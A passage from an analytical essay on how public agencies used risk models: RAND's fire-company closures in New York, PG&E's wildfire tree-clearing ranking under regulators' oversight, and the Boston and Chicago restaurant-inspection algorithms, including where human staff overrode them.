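This criticism applies to only some of the tools. Kolesar's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975) subtracts the average number of busy companies from the total. That average is the alarm rate multiplied by the total time that companies spend on each alarm, so four alarms an hour, each using one company-hour, would keep four companies busy. The average can still mislead, because the worst fires may come on nights when nearly every company is out. The firehouse-siting model, which the institute finished in 1975, was cruder. Green and Kolesar describe its response times as "static" and say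 that it played a central role in later closure decisions.

The charge about traffic is weaker. Flood says RAND's data showed that traffic played no role in how fast companies travelled. In *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975) reported from a field experiment that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speeds. According to the full results, as Wolfe quotes them, speeds fell by about 20 per cent in the morning rush hour, which adds a quarter to the travel time. But ignoring this slowdown would also have made coverage look better than it was in congested midtown Manhattan, so it cannot easily explain a bias against the South Bronx.

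The data had problems. Some firefighters threw the stopwatches against firehouse walls, and the analysts recruited moderately busy companies because they thought the busiest had no time to record their trips. The data also covered only trips that started at a firehouse. Green and Kolesar say that tests in other cities later confirmed the relation between distance and travel time. This gives some support to the formula, but it doesn't show how often a Bronx company was available to respond.

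A deeper limitation is that response time does not measure everything a fire company does. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* estimated that between 3 and 7 per cent of fires were already serious when companies were dispatched. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share that were serious on arrival typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile, presumably a relative increase, for example from 5.0 fires in 100 to about 5.25. On that estimate, an extra tenth of a mile hardly matters. But the estimate hardly reflects the risk that too few crews remain to fight the fire, which residents of a busy district had most reason to fear.

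Some of what critics call error was a choice about fairness that better data could not have settled. In an affidavit for a 1974 lawsuit, O'Hagan said the department had divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them by fire hazard. It then looked for regions where companies arrived much faster than in similar ones, and picked companies there whose neighbours could cover for them. A department that tries to equalize response times will tend to take companies from places where companies arrive quickly, even if those places have more fires. Another RAND model let managers choose how far to favour equal times across regions over the lowest citywide average.

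The record therefore supports part of Flood's first accusation. Some of the tools understated the effect of a closure in a busy district, and the errors he identifies mostly made poor districts look better protected than they were. The record does not show how many closure decisions a more accurate model would have changed.

### Which companies closed

In the first round of closures, in November 1972, the fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975). Flood counts the same changes as 13 closures and seven openings.

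According to court records, O'Hagan announced a second round of eight closures on 27 November 1974. By Wolfe's account, Mayor Abraham Beame had wanted twelve, but O'Hagan persuaded him to cut auxiliary units instead of the other four companies. The four that stayed open would be a good place to look for political influence.

A third round came with the city's near-bankruptcy. On 2 July 1975 the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies. It reopened 14 of them two days later, when state money arrived, and the other seven about two weeks after that. It closed seven companies in November. Wolfe compiled these borough totals from an unofficial list of companies:

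| Borough | Opened, 1965–77 | Disbanded, 1965–77 | Closed briefly in July 1975 | Closed in November 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Brooklyn | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Manhattan | 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Queens | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Staten Island | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

This count begins in 1965, so the Bronx's gain in companies, which seems to contradict Flood, includes the expansion that came before the cuts. Between 1967 and 1970 the department formed 12 second companies like Engine 85, six of them in the Bronx, and in 1972 and 1974 it disbanded or moved ten of the 12. Boroughs are also too large a unit for this question, since Manhattan includes both Harlem and the Upper East Side.

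The totals are hard to reconcile. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978 and ten companies permanently disbanded, Wolfe lists 28 disbanded since 1965, and Flood says the city closed or moved 50 units. The totals probably differ partly because only some include relocated companies and special units such as fireboats.

### The charge that officials skipped companies

In the article that Benjamin reposted, Flood says the models' early results suited the politicians because they put the cuts in districts with little influence. The models began to point to closures in wealthier neighbourhoods only as the cuts deepened, he says. If he is right, the later override of the models cannot explain the 1972 closures.

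Flood's main source is Elmer Chapman, a retired chief who ran the department's planning bureau. Chapman said that officials mostly used the models, but that "you couldn't get away with" closing a firehouse near a judge's home. According to Flood, he also said that officials could skip down the list to a company in a poorer neighbourhood. The accusation depends on this last claim, which is mostly in Flood's words, and Wolfe says Chapman believes he was misquoted.

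Rae Archibald, a RAND analyst who became an assistant fire commissioner, said that the firehouse where O'Hagan kept his car was never going to close. He also said that O'Hagan made analysts rerun the models when he disliked the results. Wolfe replies that anyone who uses a simulation runs it repeatedly with different inputs. She is right, but a chief who stops only when he likes the result has overridden the model, and there is no record that he did.

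There are few documented cases of political influence keeping a fire company open. Wolfe says Flood names no affluent neighbourhood that kept its company this way. Tom Henderson, a retired Bronx firefighter, said that pressure from a local politician had kept Engine 89 in the Bronx open, but department records show that it closed in July 1975 and reopened 17 days later. Wolfe also gives one counterexample, though it does not show that other protests failed. In November 1972 the city closed Engine 267 in Queens five days after a state assemblyman objected to the closure.

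RAND's own analysts, Green and Kolesar, concede that other considerations, "some overtly political", affected the closures, but they do not say which ones or who benefited. They also report that the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked sharply in the evening. The analysts proposed several ways to match crews to alarms, and the firefighters' union defeated all of them.

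Two lawsuits challenged the changes, but neither settled the dispute. Firefighters' union president Michael Maye and others sued over the 1972 changes in *Maye v. Lindsay* (Stewart, 1972). Opponents of the 1974 closures went to court three days before they were due to take effect, in *Towns v. Beame* (Cannella, 1974). Witnesses testified that minority residents made up 90 to 99 per cent of the population in seven of the eight areas affected. Judge Cannella doubted that more than five were minority areas, but assumed seven for the sake of argument. He accepted that the city had relied solely on neutral data and refused to halt the closures.

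The judge was deciding whether the closures were racially discriminatory, and had only a two-day hearing, though his ruling is often treated as a verdict on the models. He wrote that it was not the court's duty to examine the city's political motives. The plaintiffs withdrew both cases before trial.

Politics probably influenced some closures, since several people involved say so. It is plausible but unproven that officials regularly moved closures from influential neighbourhoods to poorer ones. To test this claim, a historian would need the models' original lists of candidates for closure, a list of the companies actually closed, and the reasons for each difference between them.

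### Fires, housing and rival explanations

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, urban epidemiologists who began studying RAND's fire reports in 1973, had concluded by 1978 that the cuts RAND recommended "had triggered an epidemic of building fires" and worsened an epidemic of abandonment, according to Verso's *Benign neglect and planned shrinkage*. Fires and abandonment can worsen each other, because fires drive out tenants and empty buildings are more likely to burn. Flood's publisher, Penguin Random House, goes further in *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, blaming the displacement of more than 600,000 people entirely on the withdrawal of fire protection.

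The Wallaces attacked the analysts' professional competence in *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980). Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations about New York, although the paper they were responding to barely mentioned the city.

Some of the most striking figures are wrong. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* repeats Flood's claim that one Bronx neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe cites census tables showing that the 836 were homes, not buildings, and that the number of homes rose to 1,009. Elsewhere in the Bronx, by Wolfe's own count, 38 census tracts did lose at least half their homes in that decade.

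Her figures from the department's annual reports allow a rough look at the timing:

| Year | Building fires in the city | Building fires in the Bronx | Bronx fires in vacant buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 | 1,885 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 | 4,130 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 | 4,613 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 | 2,127 |

Between 1969 and 1976, building fires rose by 28 per cent in the Bronx and 17 per cent in the rest of the city. Nearly nine-tenths of the Bronx increase was in vacant buildings, although the 1975 and 1976 figures also include partly vacant buildings in poor condition. This fits both the view that abandonment drove the fires and the Wallaces' account, in which fires caused much of the abandonment. Fewer residents and buildings were left by 1978, so the fall in fires by then does not show that the closures were justified.

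Alarms had nearly doubled before the first closures, so the closures cannot have started the crisis. Flood himself says that poverty and ageing, overcrowded housing were already increasing the number of fires. Borough totals are not enough to establish how much worse the closures made the fires. That would require comparing neighbourhoods that lost companies with similar ones that did not.

Arson is the main rival explanation for the fires, and nobody counted it well. Flood says it never exceeded 7 per cent of fires. In 1977, a fire chief estimated that 25 to 40 per cent of building fires were deliberate, most of which fire marshals never investigated. Flood's figure is unreliable partly because, as he notes, the city had severely cut the marshals' programme. The chief's figure was only an estimate.

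Flood reports that, besides closing fire companies, the city cut fire inspections by 70 per cent and let alarm boxes and hydrants fail. The number of firefighters fell from 14,325 in 1970 to about 11,500 in 1975. RAND's analysts say that the mayor's office demanded the later closures and that the analysts only helped to find the least harmful ones. That is a fair defence against the charge that they caused the cuts, but City Hall also used the models to persuade judges and the public that the cuts would do little damage.

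Even a reliable estimate of the harm would not show whether the model's flaws or officials' overrides caused it. Losing a fire company had the same effect on a neighbourhood's protection whether it closed because the model left out busy evenings or because officials let a judge keep his local company.

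## Tree work along California power lines: Pacific Gas and Electric and its risk ranking

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, ranks its power lines by wildfire risk to decide where to clear trees first. State regulators obtained both the rankings and a record of the miles PG&E's crews had cleared. The New York fire closures are harder to judge because the models' original lists are not available.

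A branch that falls on a live line can start a fire. PG&E entered bankruptcy in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires in its territory. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it emerge in 2020 on conditions that included a six-step oversight process. The process starts with extra reporting and can end with PG&E losing its right to operate, according to CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021).

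PG&E called its extra tree work "enhanced vegetation management". Contractors inspected the trees along a line, crews trimmed or removed any that threatened it, and inspectors verified the work. About 25,500 miles of PG&E's local lines run through districts with a high fire threat, according to CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022), and the company aimed to cover 1,800 miles a year. One pass would take about 14 years at that rate, so it mattered which lines came first.

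### Three rankings of the same lines

PG&E built its first model in 2018. The model scored each circuit, a line that distributes power to customers, on how likely it was to fail, how a fire there would spread and what damage it would do, and how easily people could escape. Unlike Flint's risk scores, which were probabilities, PG&E's combined the chance of a fire with its consequences. A circuit beside a town with one road out could therefore rank above one that was more likely to start a fire.

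For 2020, PG&E added a second method, the Risk Value Overlay. It averaged scores for wildfire, capacity, reliability, safety and deliberate power shutoffs in dangerous weather, giving all five equal weight. For example, a circuit that scored 95 for wildfire and 20 on everything else would average 35. It would rank below a circuit that scored 30 for wildfire and 50 on everything else, which would average 46.

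The overlay may also have contained a mistake. CPUC's *Audit of PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program in 2020* (2021) noted that 100 seemed to mean the lowest risk on the safety scale but the highest on the other four. If so, a circuit whose safety score worsened from 80 to 20 would have dropped 12 points in the overall average and looked less urgent.

The auditors had trouble finding out which ranking PG&E used. They asked for it in July 2020 and in late September received a list of 696 circuits dated February 2019. In November, while disputing two defects that inspectors had found, PG&E first mentioned that it had replaced that list. It sent the overlay in December and another ranking in January 2021. PG&E later admitted that it had answered the regulators' questions too narrowly.

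Only four of the top 20 circuits on the September list were also in January's top 20, and the circuit ranked second in September was 180th in January.

### Where the crews went in 2020

In 2020, PG&E completed 1,878 miles of enhanced tree work on 161 circuits, slightly more than its target. CPUC found that less than 5 per cent of this work was on the 20 circuits that PG&E ranked highest for risk. The top 20 on PG&E's September list received 59 miles, or 3.2 per cent of the total, and the top 20 on its January list received 92 miles, or 4.9 per cent. Nearly 20 of the 59 miles were on one circuit, Middletown, according to Lake County News' *CPUC places PG&E into enhanced oversight process due to ‘insufficient' progress*. Crews did no work on four of the September top 20 and nine of the January top 20.

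These shares mean little without knowing how many miles the top circuits contained. The auditors reported that crews had completed an average of 4.2 per cent of the high-threat miles on the September top 20 and 4.5 per cent on the January top 20. The 2020 work covered about 7.4 per cent of all 25,500 high-threat miles. PG&E therefore seems to have done less work on its highest-ranked circuits than it would have if it had chosen miles at random.

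If those averages hold across all 20 circuits in each group, the September group had about 1,400 high-threat miles and the January group about 2,000. Crews who followed either ranking strictly would have spent at least three-quarters of the year on just 20 circuits.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PG&E because it counts only work done in 2020. The company had also used the 2018 model to plan its 2019 work, and if crews cleared parts of the top circuits that year, they had less reason to return. But PG&E did not offer this as one of its main explanations.

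### Why the work went elsewhere

PG&E gave three main reasons in the plan it later submitted to the CPUC. First, crews had started 2020 with a large backlog from 2019, which the company had not chosen purely by risk, and they completed much of it before PG&E finalized its 2020 plan in April. Second, the overlay gave wildfire risk less weight by adding four other concerns. Third, PG&E's goal was to do 50 per cent of its work on the riskiest 50 per cent of circuits.

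The company could meet that goal with little use of its risk ranking. If the riskier half of the circuits contains half the miles, picking miles at random would meet it on average. A manager could also meet it without doing any tree work along the top 20 circuits.

The overlay can account for PG&E's departures from the September list, but it explains less than the company suggested. The January list closely matched the overlay's own ranking of the riskiest circuits, and crews did no work on nine of January's top 20, so PG&E departed from its newer ranking too.

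Mileage targets probably played a large part. PG&E told the CPUC auditors that "each region was given a total year-end mileage target", along with a list of circuits to work on. The auditors concluded that PG&E was planning by regional targets rather than by risk. The regions could still have started with their riskiest circuits, but evidently they did not.

A target in miles also rewards crews for choosing easy miles. The work list in PG&E's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process Corrective Action Plan 90-Day Report* (2021) includes two stretches of line, near Garberville and Red Bluff, with almost the same risk score. The forecasts of tree work, which are apparently counts of trees, come to about 530 per mile at Garberville and 17 at Red Bluff. A manager short of miles in December could add them much faster by sending crews to Red Bluff.

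PG&E's records for 2020 do not show how often managers made that choice. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, argued that managers had put "paper compliance" with the company's targets ahead of reducing risk. The auditors also found that the mileage records were not always reliable. Inspectors found that work was unfinished at one site and had not started at another, though PG&E had recorded both as complete.

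Access was an obstacle, although PG&E did not list it among its main reasons for 2020. By the middle of 2021, crews had finished less than two of the 23 miles on the highest-ranked stretch, near Rio Dell. Environmental restrictions were holding up work on half of the stretch, and residents had refused work on most of another mile. It is sensible to move crews elsewhere while such disputes continue, as long as they return.

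PG&E did not blame councillors or residents for its choices in 2020, and CPUC did not find that either group had influenced those choices. Unfinished work, a poor scoring method and targets measured in miles were enough to produce a result that would have raised suspicions of electoral pressure if a city council had been responsible.

Local promises slightly affected the plan in 2021. PG&E added one stretch near San Luis Obispo, outside the riskiest fifth, after its staff made a promise to a local advisory council and to people at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The area had a narrow road in and out, little mobile phone coverage and a recent small fire. PG&E also moved another stretch up its list because of a promise to a federal judge, William Alsup, but that stretch was already in the riskiest tenth.

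### Oversight, step by step

CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, told PG&E in November 2020 that staff were investigating whether to begin the special oversight process. The audit followed in February 2021, and on 15 April CPUC placed the company in the first step of that process. CPUC's executive director, Rachel Peterson, called the findings "red flags", Insurance Journal (2021) reported.

PG&E did not contest the main finding. It told the CPUC that the auditors and a federal monitor had already raised the same concerns, that it had made significant improvements, and that it wanted only minor changes to the order. Lake County News' *CPUC directs PG&E to address issues in wildfire mitigation plan* quotes a statement in which PG&E said it had "largely delivered" on its 2020 wildfire plan but had found gaps in how it carried out the work. The claim that it largely delivered is fair if the plan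 is judged by the number of miles worked.

The Utility Reform Network wanted the CPUC to go straight to the second step, partly because PG&E had not self-reported the problem. The CPUC declined, but also required PG&E to explain how it made and changed its work list.

PG&E had 20 days to submit a corrective action plan and then had to report every 90 days. It had to describe its model, list its planned work, explain any work on lines other than the riskiest and set milestones for the year. A senior officer had to verify that the company was following the ranking.

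CPUC loosened the requirement to follow the risk ranking while drafting its order. The first draft would have required an officer to verify that PG&E was sending enhanced work to the highest-risk lines first. After PG&E asked for changes, the revised version required this for "a substantial majority" of the work. The order therefore allowed more exceptions than the court-ordered list in Flint, which the city had to finish before it dug elsewhere.

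In the plan it submitted on 6 May 2021, PG&E now ranked smaller units called circuit protection zones, the stretches of line between two protective devices, and adjusted the scores for the number of trees. It aimed to do at least 80 per cent of its work in the riskiest 20 per cent of zones, four times what random choice would achieve if zones were equally long. The target was 1,800 miles, but the work list covered about 2,400 so that managers could replace blocked miles with others that also ranked highly.

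Managers who wanted to change the list had to fill in a form. An internal board reviewed it, and a committee chaired by the chief risk officer had to approve the change. This slowed overrides but left a record of who wanted each one and why.

One early correction to the ranking came from staff who knew the lines and noticed that the San Joaquin circuits were missing from the top of the list. One dataset used "NO2" in a circuit's name and another used "#2", so the program had listed the circuit as having no remaining work. After PG&E fixed the error, one zone rose from 2,765th to 40th. It had 67 miles of unfinished work, more than crews had completed on the entire September top 20 in 2020. PG&E then added a check for areas where missing data could change a zone's rank.

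In August 2021, Batjer wrote to PG&E again, this time about whether to move the company further into the process, according to CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. PG&E stayed in the first step. CPUC staff held two public workshops, sent 12 requests for data, interviewed managers and contractors, and sat in on the daily meetings where PG&E tracked the work. CPUC released the company from the process on 1 December 2022, after finding that it had completed the required corrections (CPUC (2022)).

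### Results under oversight

The share of work on high-ranked lines rose sharply, though the usual figures exaggerate the change. CPUC judged 2020 by the top 20 circuits, but it judged later years by the top 20 per cent of zones, which is a much larger group. PG&E's list for the first half of 2021 allows a closer comparison:

| Period | Group | Miles in group | All miles completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
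| 2020 | Top 20 circuits, September list | 59 | 1,878 | 3.2% |
| 2020 | Top 20 circuits, January list | 92 | 1,878 | 4.9% |
| January to June 2021 | Top 20 zones | 217 | 596 | 36% |
| All of 2021 | Top 20 per cent of zones | 1,941 | 1,983 | 98% |
| January to June 2022 | Top 20 per cent of zones | 933 | 934 | 99.9% |

The rise from less than 5 per cent to 36 per cent is the best evidence that crews changed where they worked. It probably understates the change, because a zone is part of a circuit and the top 20 zones contained only 558 miles of unfinished work. But crews did not follow the ranking strictly. By the end of June 2021, they had completed 379 miles outside the top 20 zones, while 341 miles within them remained unfinished.

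PG&E kept its annual target of 1,800 miles throughout 2021 and beat it. The target did little harm once PG&E also set a strict rule about where those miles had to be and regulators checked the results, so a volume target does not have to pull crews away from the riskiest lines.

For 2022, the company moved on to zones 101 to 253 of the same ranking, while continuing work on unfinished stretches from the first 100. Its wildfire plan for 2026 to 2028 uses a fourth version of the model, which PG&E says covers 11,800 circuit segments. The plan identifies the riskiest segments by risk per mile of overhead line. This measure is better for choosing where to work when the number of miles is fixed, since a long circuit can have a high total risk even if each mile is fairly safe.

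### Compliance and fires

The CPUC based its decision to release PG&E on where crews had worked, not on whether fewer fires had started. PG&E had forecast that its 2020 plan would cut ignitions caused by vegetation, equipment failure and animals by 10 per cent from the 2019 level, partly because it would put the riskiest work first, but the audit concluded that the company had not put that work first.

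E3, a consultancy that PG&E hired to review its 2021 model, considered the design suitable for predicting ignitions from the company's equipment. But E3 and the CPUC's safety staff noted that PG&E had not compared the model's results before and after tree work to show how much the predicted risk had fallen. Even that comparison would not have measured whether there were fewer fires.

Tree work is harder to evaluate than Flint's excavations, which let crews see whether a pipe was lead. A crew that removes a tree never learns whether the tree would have struck the line, so PG&E cannot calculate a hit rate like Flint's. The large differences between PG&E's rankings are also a reason to doubt that its highest-ranked circuits in 2020 were always the most dangerous.

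Total fire counts would not settle the matter either. Suppose the miles cleared in one year would otherwise have produced 20 per cent of all fires started by trees touching lines, and clearing prevents half of those. The total would fall by 10 per cent, which one unusually dry or windy year could hide.

A better test would compare zones near the end of the 2021 list with the zones ranked just below them, most of which had to wait until 2022. Their risk scores were similar, so fewer tree-caused fires in the listed zones during the wait would suggest that the work had helped. The test would be imprecise, because crews did not finish the 2021 list on time and a few dozen zones may have very few fires in a year.

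## Restaurant inspections: a field pilot and the Chicago model

Every restaurant inspection produces findings that a city can compare with a model's predictions. Boston did this in 2016 by giving inspectors lists that mixed their own choices with those of two algorithms. Chicago put a model into regular use and published its code and data, which let outsiders check it.

### Boston's forecasting tournament

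Boston found its model through an open contest run with the review site Yelp and DrivenData, a company that hosts data-science competitions. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing City Government*, report that entrants received 34,879 inspection records going back to 2006, along with Yelp reviews of the same restaurants, and had twelve weeks to build an algorithm that predicted violations. More than 700 people signed up, and 23 submitted final entries for a first prize of $3,000. The organizers judged the entries on inspections made after the deadline, so entrants could not fit their algorithms to the results.

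During the six-week test, inspectors visited 364 restaurants and found 1,593 minor, 153 major and 341 severe violations. The contest scored these at one, two and five points each, for a total of 3,604 points, or 9.9 per restaurant. Glaeser and colleagues estimated that inspecting 364 restaurants chosen by the winning algorithm would have yielded 5,406 points, 50 per cent more, and that using the runner-up would have yielded 32 per cent more.

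Those gains were predictions. The algorithms could choose from every restaurant in the data, including many that nobody inspected during the test, so the true number of violations at those restaurants is unknown. The estimate also assumed that inspectors would visit the restaurants the algorithm chose.

### Three rankings on one docket

The city adapted the runner-up's algorithm for a pilot because its staff could run it more easily than the winner's. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues published the results in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024). An early draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), names the city as Boston. A later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), doesn't name the city but gives most of the figures below.

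Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, each assigned to at least one of 22 wards for two years at a time. They were supposed to inspect every restaurant twice a year but reached only about 40 per cent of them. The head inspector wanted inspectors to prioritise the greatest risks to public health, with short journeys as a secondary aim.

The pilot ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016, in four two-week periods. In each period, inspectors first listed restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team then produced two other rankings for each ward. The simple ranking used each restaurant's average number of past violations. The complex ranking used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. It drew on past inspections and on Yelp reviews, ratings, prices and opening hours.

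The data team took equal numbers of restaurants, usually 15 to 21, from the top of each ranking, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into a single docket. The department asked inspectors to work down the docket in order. It told them that data had helped identify the added restaurants as likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms. Because inspectors had submitted their own lists first, the researchers knew roughly which restaurants the inspectors would have visited without the added names.

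Inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the pilot's dockets. For the last two periods, the city carried unvisited restaurants over to the new dockets, so the three rankings may no longer have had equal shares of the dockets. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 visited restaurants that at least one ranking had placed in its top 20. They got similar results from the first one or two periods alone, before the change. They also excluded urgent visits, such as those prompted by complaints.

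### What inspectors found, and what they skipped

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average points at visited restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple ranking only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex ranking only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm averaged about five more violation points than those picked only by inspectors. Five points is the score for one severe violation, such as inadequate refrigeration. The gap is more than 70 per cent of the inspectors' average, but it excludes restaurants that both inspectors and an algorithm picked. Including the restaurants they shared with one algorithm raises the inspectors' average to 7.4 and cuts the algorithms' advantage to about 60 per cent. In the 2019 draft, which used a somewhat different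 sample, the advantage was around 50 per cent.

The simple ranking did only 0.15 points worse than the complex one, but the pilot was too small to show that the two were equally good. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about four points in favour of one to about four points in favour of the other. A department with limited money would still have good reason to start with the simple ranking, which needs only an average of records it already holds.

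Inspectors were about half as likely to visit restaurants picked by an algorithm as those they picked themselves. They skipped 70 per cent of the restaurants that appeared on more than one ranking, although the ones they visited had the most violations. Nearly every inspector followed this pattern, so a few stubborn individuals cannot explain it.

The table allows a rough estimate of how many points inspectors missed because of the overrides. They found about 2,580 points in their 280 visits. If they had visited the same share of each group, they would have found about 2,890, or 12 per cent more. If they had gone to all 176 restaurants on more than one ranking and used their other 104 visits on the algorithms' remaining picks, they would have found about 3,770, or 46 per cent more. Both estimates assume that the skipped restaurants had as many violations as the visited ones in the same group.

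The docket probably still helped. The visited restaurants on inspectors' own lists, including those that an algorithm had also picked, averaged about 7.9 points. All 280 averaged 9.2, or 16 per cent more. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the gains in prediction "did not result in improved decisions", but in their summary for managers they write that the gains did not "fully translate" into better decisions. The second description fits the figures better.

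### Whether the visited restaurants were typical

The comparison has a selective-labels problem, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. If inspectors visited only the most suspicious-looking of the algorithms' picks, the algorithms will seem better than they were.

Glaeser and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing rankings. Among the restaurants visited, those that only inspectors had picked ranked about tenth on average. Those that only an algorithm had picked ranked about one place lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inspectors therefore do not seem to have chosen only from the top of the algorithms' lists. The algorithms' advantage was also about the same throughout the top 20.

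This test detects only selection related to rank. Suppose an inspector skips a restaurant because she knows the owner has just rebuilt the kitchen. The ranking doesn't include that fact, so her choice need not affect the average rank of the restaurants she visits. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that the skipped restaurants could have been much cleaner.

To close the whole gap, the restaurants that inspectors skipped on an algorithm's list would have had to average about five points, less than half the average at those they visited. The full list would then have matched the inspectors' 6.8 points. For that to happen, inspectors would have had to be much better at spotting dirty kitchens among the algorithms' picks than their own lists suggest they were. They likely did favor the dirtier restaurants to some extent, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

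Inspectors may also have searched the added restaurants more thoroughly. They had written their own lists, so they could recognize the additions, and they knew these restaurants had been flagged using data as likely to have violations. The comparison of ranks cannot detect this. The city could have checked by having a second inspector visit a sample of restaurants without knowing where each name came from.

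The inspectors' average is also an imperfect measure of how well they predict violations, because the city had asked them for the order in which they planned to visit restaurants, and some may have put convenient ones first. This matters less for judging overrides, which concern where inspectors went rather than what they could have predicted.

### Reasons for the overrides

When city staff later asked inspectors why they had departed from the docket, the most common answer was distance. Inspectors said they had tried to visit the closest restaurants while favouring those they thought most likely to have violations. Glaeser and colleagues compared the distance to each inspector's next stop with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant that an algorithm had picked, and found that the algorithm's pick was often closer.

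The overrides did not clearly serve other aims either. Restaurants that only inspectors had picked had gone 181 days on average since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple ranking and 153 for the complex one, but these differences could be due to chance. The algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of severity, so inspectors were not giving up minor violations to find serious ones. Inspectors also did not favour more popular restaurants, judging by Yelp review counts.

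In the published paper, Kim and colleagues are slightly less critical of the inspectors. They conclude that the inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other objectives, but did not substantially improve on those objectives overall.

Inspectors probably relied in part on their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected more violations at older businesses, chains, seafood restaurants and cheaper places. The restaurants they picked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 for the complex ranking and 3.2 for the simple one. The other differences were small. Distrust of algorithms is a less likely explanation, since the department had not mentioned algorithms and inspectors had reportedly welcomed the use of data. Favours to restaurant owners also seem unlikely, because inspectors changed wards every two years.

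Fairness might have justified some overrides. In the 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues report that about 54 per cent of the restaurants the algorithms picked served what they call ethnic cuisine, compared with 32 per cent of those the inspectors picked. These restaurants may have had more violations, or past inspectors may have treated them more harshly. A manager could reasonably accept finding fewer violations to avoid singling them out, but a rule for allocating inspections would do this more openly than letting each inspector skip addresses.

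The city experimented with targeted inspections for a few more years, then returned to scheduling by the number of inspections each restaurant required and by complaints.

### Other cities' departments

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go. In the later draft, which is based on the first 29 departments, seven used some kind of data-driven algorithm, and every department that had tried a sophisticated one had replaced it with something simpler. About three-quarters of the 29 were behind on their inspection targets. Departments that used no algorithm mostly thought they lacked the data or the expertise, although all of them had records of past inspections, which were all that Boston's simple ranking needed.

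Managers had sensible reasons for leaving inspectors some discretion. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, because they are busier and more likely to neglect hygiene. Others wanted inspectors to visit several risky restaurants in one area instead of driving across the county. Software can easily account for the baseball schedule and driving distances, so neither is a lasting reason to ignore a ranking. Two departments also said discretion protected inspectors from burnout.

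Inspectors often ignored the software. In one department, 39 per cent of 36 inspectors had never used its recommendations, and only four used them every week. Most of the others consulted them monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district. In the department's own survey, only 6 per cent called the recommendations not useful, and 44 per cent were neutral.

Government Technology's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* had proposed building "documented exceptions" into health inspections. Such a record would have been useful in Boston's pilot, because inspectors gave their reasons for overriding the model only after the pilot had ended. The researchers had to infer from distances and dates whether those reasons were true.

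### Chicago's model and its inputs

Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for 16,000 food establishments. They used to work through the full list, visiting each one within the required time, according to CityLab's *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* (2016). The health department began using a model in January 2015, and the mayor announced it that July in the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015). Inspectors still visit every establishment, most of them twice a year, so the model changes only the order of visits.

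*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent review of the model. The model estimates the probability that an inspector will cite at least one of 14 critical violations, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. Analysts fitted it to 17,075 routine inspections from 2011 to 2014, 14 per cent of which had found a critical violation.

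Ten of the model's inputs describe the restaurant and its surroundings:

- whether the last inspection found a serious violation, and whether it found a critical one;
- the time since that inspection, and whether the business licence was more than four years old;
- licences for alcohol and tobacco;
- the day's high temperature;
- recent burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for new rubbish carts nearby.

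Each of the other six inputs identifies a group of inspectors. To keep individual inspectors anonymous, the city grouped them by how readily they cited critical violations and named the six groups after Chicago's train lines.

The model is a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. A past critical violation multiplies the odds of another by about 1.5. The inspector's group has a much larger effect. The last column below uses the model's weights to score one invented restaurant, changing only the group:

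| Inspector group | Inspections in the training data | Hit rate | Score for the same restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 35% |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 23% |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 12% |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 8% |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 5% |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 3% |

Kannan and colleagues say that the input refers to the inspector who made the previous visit, while *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) treats it as the inspector making the coming visit. The difference matters little in practice if inspectors keep returning to the same part of the city. Either way, the input can move a restaurant far up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to its kitchen.

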